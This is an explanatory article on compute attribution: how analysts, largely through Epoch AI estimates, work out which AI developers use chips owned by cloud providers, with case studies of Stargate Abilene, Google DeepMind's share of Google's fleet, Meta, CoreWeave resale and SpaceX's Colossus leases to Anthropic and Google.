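# Attributing rented cloud compute to the AI developers who use it

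## Who owns, operates and uses AI chips

Compute attribution is the task of finding out which AI developer uses which computer chips, and how much computing power each developer has in total. It is needed because the companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier developers (companies or divisions that train the most capable general AI models), rent almost all of their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. OpenAI therefore hardly appears on a list of chip owners, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI probably had more computing power at the end of 2025 than any other developer.

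### The hardware and its uses

An AI chip is a data centre processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations at once, as neural networks require. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers designed to draw images and AI researchers began using for training between about 2010 and 2012. Nvidia is the largest vendor. Google and Amazon have their own designs, called the TPU and Trainium respectively.

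One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so companies link thousands of them into a cluster with fast network connections. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the machines and supplies them with electricity and cooling. It can hold several clusters for different customers, and a cluster can also stretch across buildings.

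Developers use this hardware for training, research experiments and inference. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, or weights, as the model processes a huge body of data. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but popular models answer a great many requests, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference took up most of the world's AI compute. Training and inference also look different from outside the machine. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that inference clusters need constant internet traffic to serve customers, while training clusters typically read their data from local storage.

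Before a developer commits to a final training run, it tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final runs behind released models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The final runs' share of computation was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

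Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If the 2024 proportion still held, final training runs used roughly a twentieth of the total. The number of chips a developer has is therefore a poor guide to the size of its largest training run.

### The chain of roles

The designer, owner and operator of an AI chip, the owner of the building that houses it, and the AI developer that uses it can all be different companies. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns and operates in buildings that belong to other companies.

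| Role | What the company does | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Designs and sells the chips | Nvidia |
| Server assembler | Builds the chips into servers and racks | Foxconn, according to press reports |
| Chip owner | Buys the finished racks | Oracle |
| Data centre owner | Owns the buildings | A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Cloud operator | Runs the machines and sells access to them | Oracle |
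| Tenant | Contracts for capacity | Oracle for the buildings, OpenAI for the computing power |
| Developer | Decides which models to train and run | OpenAI |
| Customer | Uses the finished model | People and businesses that use OpenAI's products |

Assemblers do a substantial part of the work. In *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories*, Nvidia says one of its rack-sized GB200 NVL72 systems has 1.2 million parts. Dell builds such systems for cloud providers such as CoreWeave. The evidence that Foxconn is the assembler at Abilene is thin, since TrendForce's *Foxconn Reportedly Lands Exclusive AI Server Orders for U.S. Stargate AI Project* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's unnamed sources. The report is plausible because Foxconn is Nvidia's main producer of AI racks and, according to TrendForce's *Foxconn Teams Up With OpenAI on AI Hardware*, supplied OpenAI indirectly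 before the two companies began to work together directly. Assemblers matter for attribution because they can be a vendor's immediate customer. Epoch AI points out that vendors such as Nvidia book revenue when they deliver to that customer, which may not be the company that will install the machines.

The evidence about the buildings is firmer. Crusoe (2025), which built the campus, announced in May 2025 that it was funding the eight buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and the data centre investor Primary Digital Infrastructure. Data Center Dynamics reported in *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* that another company, Lancium, owns the land. In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson said Oracle was responsible for sourcing and operating the supercomputer. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted a press report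 that Oracle would buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the site and lease the computing power to OpenAI.

It would have been hard to trace the site to OpenAI from the property papers. In *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis described the first phase as fully leased to an unnamed "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". (A hyperscaler is one of the largest data centre companies.) The tenant was almost certainly Oracle, whose cloud runs there; OpenAI was not a Fortune 100 company. Crusoe mentioned neither Oracle nor OpenAI in its financing announcement. Four months later Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud, with early training and inference under way, but again did not mention OpenAI. Each company had reason to identify its own customer or to keep quiet about it, but no reason to identify that customer's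 customers.

Oracle holds several roles at Abilene, but elsewhere different companies may hold them. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from neoclouds, the newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips, and rents it on to its own customers, so it sells access to machines it does not own. Google, by contrast, designs and owns chips, runs a cloud and has a frontier developer, Google DeepMind, inside the company. But knowing that Google owns a chip is not enough to identify its user, because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and outside customers.

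A data center's location is even weaker evidence of who uses its chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but many of these systems are open to remote users through cloud services. Knowing both the builder and the location is not enough to identify the user either. Crusoe is constructing a second set of buildings beside the Stargate campus, originally planned as an extension for OpenAI and Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Microsoft acquired the site instead and is the likely user.

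### Capacity and training compute

The word "compute" covers two quantities that are easy to confuse. Capacity is the number of operations that a set of chips can perform each second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Capacity relates to training compute as an engine's power relates to the energy it delivers over a journey.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts state capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), taking Nvidia's H100 as the unit. The conversion is

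H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100).

An H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the figure used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A GB200 is equal to about 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). Each building at Abilene holds about 50,000 GB200s or their equivalent, so each provides about 127,000 H100e, and all eight provide about 1.02 million. This agrees with Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which puts the campus at 1.019 million H100e, or 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second, as of November 2026. That estimate assumes that the last two buildings were operating by then, though Oracle had given no date for them.

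H100e measures theoretical performance. It leaves out memory and the speed of the network between chips, both of which affect how much useful work a cluster does. A million H100e spread across fifty sites is also not a substitute for a million on one network.

To get from capacity to training compute one needs two more numbers: how long the run lasts, and what fraction of the peak rate the chips actually achieve. Suppose that OpenAI gave all of Abilene to a single training run for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at a quarter of the peak rate:

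2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second × 0.25 × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Assuming a quarter of peak performance is reasonable, since Epoch AI uses a range of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. Epoch's percentages are mostly measured against peak 16-bit performance, which on these chips is half the peak used here. A 16-bit run at the same percentage would therefore total about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

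Laws usually set thresholds in total operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the rate above, the Abilene campus would pass that threshold in about five and a half hours, while a developer with 1,000 H100e would need nearly eight months. A chip count can therefore rule out small developers with some confidence, but for a large one it gives only a very high upper limit on what the developer could have trained.

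### Why governments want to know

Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" to mean a government's ability to understand how actors use, develop and deploy AI, and which of them matter most to the development of frontier models. They argue that governments need visibility to enforce laws. If a company ignores a law requiring safety measures during the training of frontier models, no court can penalize it unless someone knows that the training took place. Governments also need visibility to forecast AI progress and to check that both sides keep an international agreement. Chips are a natural thing to monitor because they are physical, countable and hard to make, while data and algorithms can be copied at no cost. But a regulator that knows where large concentrations of chips are and who owns them may still not know who is using them, they add, since most AI development happens on rented chips.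 They suggest that cloud providers and developers could fill this gap by reporting large-scale use.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) stress that training compute also has two advantages for regulators: a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a third party such as a cloud provider could potentially check the figure without seeing proprietary information. They recommend using training compute to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

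Training compute is only a rough measure of a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between initial training and abilities has weakened as developers get more out of synthetic data and out of letting models compute for longer before they answer. Some narrow models could also be dangerous even if trained with little compute. And a register of who is training what would be valuable to spies and competitors, so Sastry and colleagues warn that mandatory reporting could defeat its own purpose. These are good reasons to keep such a register small and well guarded, but ownership data still shows little about who is training frontier models.

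### The attribution problem

The problem runs in two directions. Given a chip, name the developer that decides what runs on it. Given a developer, find the total capacity of all the chips on which it makes that decision. In symbols, let h(i) be the capacity of chip i in H100e. The total for developer d at time t is then

C(d, t) = Σ h(i), summed over every chip i whose work d decides at time t.

The formula includes the time t because the developer using a chip can change while the chip stays in place. In 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed the developer xAI, began renting Anthropic a data centre that xAI had built for its own models. From then on, the rented compute was attributable to Anthropic, even though SpaceX still owned the data centre.

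Whether a developer decides what runs on a chip is a stricter test than whether it benefits from the chip. The two tests give different results when a cloud provider hosts a developer's finished model and sells access to it directly, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models and Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's. Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over these chips and so could not switch them to research. It still counts them for Anthropic, which pays for the computing, but tries to exclude them for OpenAI, which historically did not. Including or excluding these chips changes each developer's estimate by perhaps 10% to 25%. Control is the better test for a regulator interested in training, because a developer cannot train its next model on chips it cannot redirect.

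The test is also hard to apply inside a large company. Google owns its chips, but how many of them DeepMind uses depends on internal allocation. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

A single contract or a frank spokesperson can establish who uses a site, as happened at Abilene. Calculating a developer's total compute requires data on every site and provider it uses, and any omission leads to an underestimate. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, so a count of its compute on those two clouds would have included most of the total. The same count in 2026 would have missed what it rented from SpaceX and CoreWeave.

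## How ownership figures differ from use

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

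These estimates start from the number of chips that vendors have sold and divide them among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. When a developer rents a chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns it to the cloud provider. The totals are approximate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the researchers found they had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, the second time under "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. An error of that size moves the five companies' share by about three percentage points.

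### The two sets of estimates

The table compares the compute that each developer or its parent company owned at the end of 2025 with the compute the developer used. It covers the five developers that probably had the most compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which does not yet include any Chinese developers.

| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent (H100e) | Used by the developer (H100e) | 90% interval for use |
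|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 million (Google) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 million (Meta) | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | About 0.55 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

Epoch AI has published two figures for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The table uses the one on the methodology page, 635,000 H100e. The launch post gave 615,000 H100e, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. SpaceXAI ranks fifth with either figure.

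For Google and Meta, the ownership figures count chips that vendors have sold, including some still in transit or waiting for installation. The use figures count only chips that are up and running, including those that sit idle for part of the day. Part of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from the delay between sale and operation, and would exist even if Google gave every chip to DeepMind.

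The developers rank differently in the two columns. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but its AI division probably used much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is uncertain because their intervals overlap so much. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly log-normal, the chance that OpenAI was ahead is about 60%.

### Developers that rent

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than Meta owned. Ownership data lists these chips under Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. An analyst cannot attribute each cloud provider's whole fleet to its best-known customer, because the large clouds have many customers. Epoch AI instead estimates the two developers' compute from outside evidence, mainly the electrical capacity of the data centres they use.

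Ownership figures for countries also leave out rented compute. The 5% share for Chinese companies excludes the compute they rent in data centres abroad, as Epoch AI points out, so it is a poor measure of how much compute Chinese developers can use.

SpaceXAI was the exception in 2025, when ownership figures nearly matched its use. Its Colossus 1 and 2 campuses near Memphis provided about 554,000 H100e, and other sites and cloud rentals added perhaps 61,000. That changed in May 2026, when a deal gave Anthropic the use of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that by the middle of the year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, of which roughly 1.1 million remained for its own lab. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably worth about 280,000 H100e, to Google, the largest owner of AI chips, from October.

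Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres has separate columns for owner and user, which is an improvement on listing owners alone. But the user column has Anthropic for Colossus 1 even in the 2024 and 2025 rows, when xAI was still using the site itself.

### Labs inside larger companies

For Google and Meta, ownership figures overstate the compute their AI developers use. Crediting DeepMind with all of Google's chips would overstate its compute about threefold. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to Google's own products, including the recommender systems that choose which advertisements and videos people see. Epoch AI cannot say which of these uses is largest across the big technology companies.

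Counting the same chip by owner can both understate one developer's compute and overstate another's. If Anthropic rents a TPU from Google, a list of chip owners leaves that TPU out of Anthropic's total, and an analyst who treats Google's fleet as DeepMind's adds it to DeepMind's total.

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute by starting with all the compute Google owns and narrowing it to the part DeepMind uses. Each input is a range. Epoch AI repeatedly draws a value from every range and reports the median and middle 90% of the results, so the medians below do not add or multiply exactly.

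| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips that Google owns | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million |
| TPUs that Google owns | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million |
| Total owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Share up and running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Operational fleet | 3.42 million H100e | 2.62–4.55 million |
| Google Cloud's share of the fleet | 50% | 45–55% |
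| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 57% | 40–81% |
| DeepMind's share of the whole fleet | 46% | 32–67% |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |

The last steps are simple arithmetic:

DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

DeepMind's compute ≈ 3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.57 million H100e.

The operational share is only 69% because Google's fleet was growing fast. Its holdings rose from about 1.36 million H100e to 4.98 million during 2025, so many of the chips it owned in December were only weeks or months old. The model assumes that a chip takes between one and a half and six months to go from sale to operation.

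The 50% figure for Google Cloud comes from approximate statements by the company. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said that "just over half of our ML compute" would go to the cloud business in 2026. At a conference in March, she put the 2026 share at "approximately half or just over half" (Alphabet, 2026). For 2025, Epoch AI relies on a press report that Google expected to allocate about half. It is also unclear whether Google measures the split in electrical power, money or computing capacity.

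Part of Google Cloud's half runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for business customers. Epoch AI estimates how much by comparing Google with its competitors. Anthropic probably led the market for business AI in 2025, followed by OpenAI and then Google, and all of Anthropic's inference probably took less than 1 million H100e. Business use of Gemini therefore probably took less than 1 million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the cloud half. This makes it unlikely that Gemini's share of that half was above 50%, but gives little basis for choosing between 20% and 40%.

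The best evidence on the internal half is an item in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mostly of shared AI research and came to $16.76 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute, which paid for roughly 900,000 H100e. DeepMind's compute is probably much cheaper, because Google designs most of the chips and no outside cloud provider takes a profit. A similar budget could therefore have given DeepMind about 1 million H100e for research alone, more than half of the 1.7 million in Google's internal half. But the Alphabet item also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google uses its chips for many other things, including search, maps and self-driving cars. Epoch AI treats the accounts as weak evidence and does not put them directly into the model.

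SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement. If Google Cloud took half, only about a tenth would have been left for Gemini's consumer products, search, advertising and everything else. That seems too little, given the size of Google's advertising business. Either the 40% is too high or the two figures measure different things.

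By the median estimates, DeepMind was using about 32% of the compute Google owned. Another 31% was not yet running because of installation delays, 22% served Google Cloud's other business, and 15% served Google's other products. The uncertainty is mainly about how the compute was allocated, since the interval for DeepMind's share of the fleet spans a factor of about 2.1, compared with 1.7 for the size of the operational fleet. A reliable figure from Google for DeepMind's share would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than a better count of Google's chips.

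No such figure has appeared since Epoch AI published the model in September 2026. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority over cloud sales for Google's computing capacity, but did not say how much capacity it receives, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Priority does not necessarily mean a large share, and the share can change quickly. Ashkenazi said in March that Google uses mostly TPUs internally and moves capacity to where it needs it.

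The first step of the model is also becoming harder. For 2025, Epoch AI could treat TPUs as Google's own. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that sales of TPU systems to customers contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Analysts can no longer assume that Google owns all of those chips.

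### Meta's split

Meta has no cloud division like Google's, so the main question is how it divides its chips between Meta Superintelligence Labs and the recommender systems behind its social networks. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a fifth of it in AMD chips, and that 74% of this, or 1.72 million, was running. It attributes 52% of the running capacity, or about 892,000 H100e, to the lab. It also includes about 91,000 that Meta rented from other companies, for an estimated total of 996,000.

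The 52% is little more than an informed guess, and Epoch AI calls the range "vibe-sy". SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab, while commentators on a podcast that year thought recommenders took 50–60% of the company's chips. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but that includes spending unrelated to AI. If 70% of all capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, recommenders might account for only 30% of the AI spending.

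Meta's rented compute is also uncertain. The company signed several large cloud contracts in 2025, but little of that capacity may have been available by December. The model includes a 25% chance that none of it was.

It is also unclear what counts as frontier AI at Google and Meta. Epoch AI tries to include frontier AI and basic research and exclude the core business, but the recommenders in that business are now large neural networks of the same general type as language models. Epoch AI also has no firm rule for image and video generators. Better accounts from either company would not settle the definition.

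### The five developers' share of world compute

The five developers probably used less than half of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The medians in the first table add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Converting this to a share requires knowing how much of the world's compute was running, which depends on how long chips take to install.

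Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running in December were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e, and the five developers' share is 38%. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million H100e were running.

With a two-quarter delay, the five developers' total is about 5.7 million H100e and their share is 47%, using the low end of the model's range for Google (55% of its chips) and Meta (62%). That is slightly less than half, but the intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide enough that the share could be more than half. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, which is too high because a longer delay also reduces the number of chips Google and Meta had running. For OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI alone, the share is about 22% with a one-quarter delay and 30% with two.

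The evidence on installation times is thin. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money, and later that year reduced this to weeks. The delay is longer if counted from delivery to a server assembler. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025. Epoch AI explains that applying one typical delay to every chip can mislead. If two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once, a uniform one-year delay would miss the newly sold chips that are already running, which add a lot of capacity when sales are growing fast.

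The world's remaining AI compute is spread across many users. These likely include smaller language model developers, companies that run openly available models, and groups working on recommender systems, images, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, but Epoch AI does not know how much compute they use for this. Even if a government identified every chip that the five leading developers use, it would still not know who uses most of the world's AI compute.

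The proportion has probably risen during 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to be growing faster than the industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, particularly because rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, but newer chips also deliver more computing power per dollar.

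### Models served through other companies' clouds

Epoch AI counts cloud-hosted models in Anthropic's compute total but tries to leave them out of OpenAI's, because the two developers account for these sales differently. When a business buys access to Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue, pays for the compute, and gives Amazon a share of the proceeds. When a business bought access to an OpenAI model through Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the payment as revenue and did not pay for the compute.

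Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models may have used as much as a quarter of the compute in OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100e. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from a press report that the company paid cloud providers $360 million as their share of sales in 2025. If the providers received 20–40% of what customers paid, those sales totaled $0.9–1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses about $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, hosted models took only about 10% of its total compute. That figure would nearly double at the top of the revenue range.

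Applying one rule to both developers changes the comparison between them:

| Treatment of cloud-hosted models | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | OpenAI's compute relative to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each developer's accounting | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 times |
| Exclude them for both | 1.74 million | About 1.07 million | 1.6 times |
| Include them for both | Up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | Up to 1.8 times |

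OpenAI leads in every case, but the published figures show a smaller lead than either consistent rule would. The comparison with DeepMind has the same flaw, because DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e includes roughly 600,000 for Gemini models that Google Cloud runs for businesses, while OpenAI's total leaves out the equivalent compute at Microsoft.

Estimates of hosted compute are unstable. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought that including it would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%, and about 25% to Anthropic's. By September the figures were at most about 25% for OpenAI and about 10% for Anthropic. The actual share of hosted compute may also be changing. OpenAI estimated that its own accounting rules would have cut $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion annualized revenue in early 2026. Epoch AI takes this to mean that OpenAI believed somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue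 came through cloud providers.

In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement, and OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue from hosting OpenAI's models. This weakened the case for counting that hosting as OpenAI's compute, since OpenAI now neither pays for the compute nor earns anything from it directly. But OpenAI's models still run on it, so a regulator concerned with how widely people use those models would want the figure. Epoch AI says it may track this compute as a separate category, which would let readers include or exclude it depending on their purpose.

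## How chips pass from their owner to a developer

A developer that does not own the chips it uses gets them through a contract, and the form of the contract determines which companies' names appear in public. Attribution depends on who holds legal title to the chips, who operates the machines, who decides what runs on them, and which name an outsider is likely to find.

| Arrangement | Example | Holds title to the chips | Operates the machines | Decides what runs | Name an outsider sees |
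|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-tenant campus, one owner | Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Single-tenant campus, leased buildings | Stargate, Abilene | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | Crusoe or Oracle |
| Resale between clouds | CoreWeave capacity that Microsoft rents | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | Microsoft or its customer | CoreWeave or Microsoft |
| Joint venture or special purpose company | Some xAI sites; Meta's Hyperion (planned) | Possibly the special company | Usually the AI company | The AI company | Either one |
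| Developer buys chips | Anthropic's planned TPU purchases | Anthropic | Anthropic or a data centre company | Anthropic | The building's owner or Anthropic |
| Developer as landlord | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | SpaceX |

### Campuses for a single tenant

Project Rainier is Amazon's program of data centres for Anthropic, and its main campus is in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. That was about two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated total computing capacity. Amazon designed and owns the chips, and Anthropic uses them through Amazon's own cloud service, with no other company in between.

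The evidence that Anthropic uses the campus is mostly press coverage, but it is plentiful and consistent. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the largest. It is less sure about a second Amazon campus, in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst has attributed that site to Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is likely its only user.

The type of chip is a useful but inconclusive clue to which developer uses it. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, but Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, about twice as many as the Indiana campus held. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a count of Trainium chips would miss part of its compute.

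Oracle's Abilene site has a similar arrangement but involves more companies. Someone starting from the property records there has to trace the site from the joint venture that owns the buildings to Oracle, and then to OpenAI. At Project Rainier, the same search starts at Amazon and takes only one more step to reach the developer.

Single-tenant campuses are the easiest rented sites to attribute, because correctly identifying one tenant accounts for hundreds of thousands of chips. These tenants also tend to keep using the same sites. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so a chip usually stays in its fleet for several years.

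### Clouds that rent from other clouds

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, buys and operates chips that Microsoft rents. Microsoft then either uses the machines itself or sells access to them under its own name. If it sells access, CoreWeave may not know who Microsoft's customers are.

CoreWeave reported roughly $2 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026, with 45% coming from its largest customer and 20% from its second largest. Epoch AI is almost certain that the largest was Microsoft and the second largest was OpenAI. If so, Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $900 million in the quarter and OpenAI about $400 million. OpenAI may use more of CoreWeave's chips than its own payments suggest, because Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's main suppliers and could pass on some of the chips it rents from CoreWeave. Outsiders cannot tell from CoreWeave's revenue whether Microsoft does this.

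Resale also makes lists of owners harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ownership figures group the neoclouds with many smaller owners under "Other", so Microsoft's total excludes the chips it rents from CoreWeave, even though Microsoft's customers may be using them. Adding up what each cloud has available to sell would instead count those chips twice.

### Joint ventures and special purpose companies

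A special purpose company exists to hold one asset or project. Investors put money into it, it borrows more against the asset, and it leases the asset to an AI company. The AI company pays over several years, so it needs less money at the start. A joint venture can serve the same purpose, with the AI company as a part-owner.

Epoch AI reports that outside investors or data centre developers own part of some xAI data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a large data centre that Meta is building. It still credits each whole site to the AI company because it aims to show who controls the compute. This informal rule works better for attribution than legal title would.

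Whether a record of chip sales leads to the operator depends on what the special company owns. At Abilene, the joint venture owns the buildings and Oracle buys the chips, so the record would still lead to the operator. If the special company buys the chips, the record may lead only to an investment vehicle whose name means nothing to an outsider.

Even a company's own description can be imprecise about who owns its chips. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the company as the owner and operator of the Colossus data centres. Elsewhere in the document, SpaceX writes that it will "own or lease" its buildings and processors, and it attributes part of its higher interest costs in 2025 to financing arrangements for GPUs. SpaceX runs the machines either way, so the difference hardly affects an estimate of who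 uses them. It would affect a law that put reporting duties on the legal owner, because a financing company may have no engineers on site and no knowledge of what the chips are doing.

A technology company that owns a cluster outright can pledge it as collateral for a loan. The lender then appears in the financing documents, although it neither owns nor uses the chips.

### Developers that buy their own chips

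xAI owned most of its compute before SpaceX acquired it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly both considered owning some of theirs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

If Anthropic takes ownership of those chips, it will be both their owner and their user, so an ownership list will show the right developer. Anthropic will still need a building, electricity and maintenance, and it may get all of these from other companies, so the site's address could remain a poor guide to who uses the chips.

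Google's recent sales of TPU systems are consistent with Anthropic's plan, but they do not show that Anthropic was a buyer. Now that Google sells these systems, the same kind of TPU can belong to Google and serve DeepMind, belong to Google and serve Anthropic, or belong to Anthropic.

A developer that buys chips does not always keep using them. xAI bought the chips in Colossus 1 for its own models, and within two years another developer had taken over the site.

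### SpaceX as a landlord

xAI built Colossus 1 in the shell of a factory and had the first cluster running in 122 days. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and in June it put the combined capacity of the two sites at about 1.0 gigawatt.

By then it had begun renting part of this capacity to a competitor, Anthropic. On May 6 the companies announced a deal that gave Anthropic exclusive use of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs (Bavto, 2026). Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100e.

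The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX filed its prospectus. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity was coming into service (quoted in Willison, 2026). The 35 months at full price account for $43.75 billion of the total reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

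The agreements cover capacity at both Colossus sites. At the time of the filing, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, so SpaceX and Anthropic, two competing frontier developers, were due to share that campus. SpaceX did not state Anthropic's share of the campus in its description of the contract. Knowing the tenant is enough to attribute the compute at Colossus 1, but attributing the compute at Colossus 2 also requires knowing how SpaceX divides the machines.

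According to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use Colossus for inference. His statement is good evidence of what Anthropic intended at the time but weaker evidence of later use, because a customer with exclusive access to a cluster that xAI built for training could switch to training on it.

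The second large contract followed on June 5. According to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026), Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus supporting processors, memory and other parts. Virginia Business adds that SpaceX had until September 30 to provide the chips, with a one-month grace period. If SpaceX fell short, Google could end the agreement immediately or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionately less.

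| Term | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
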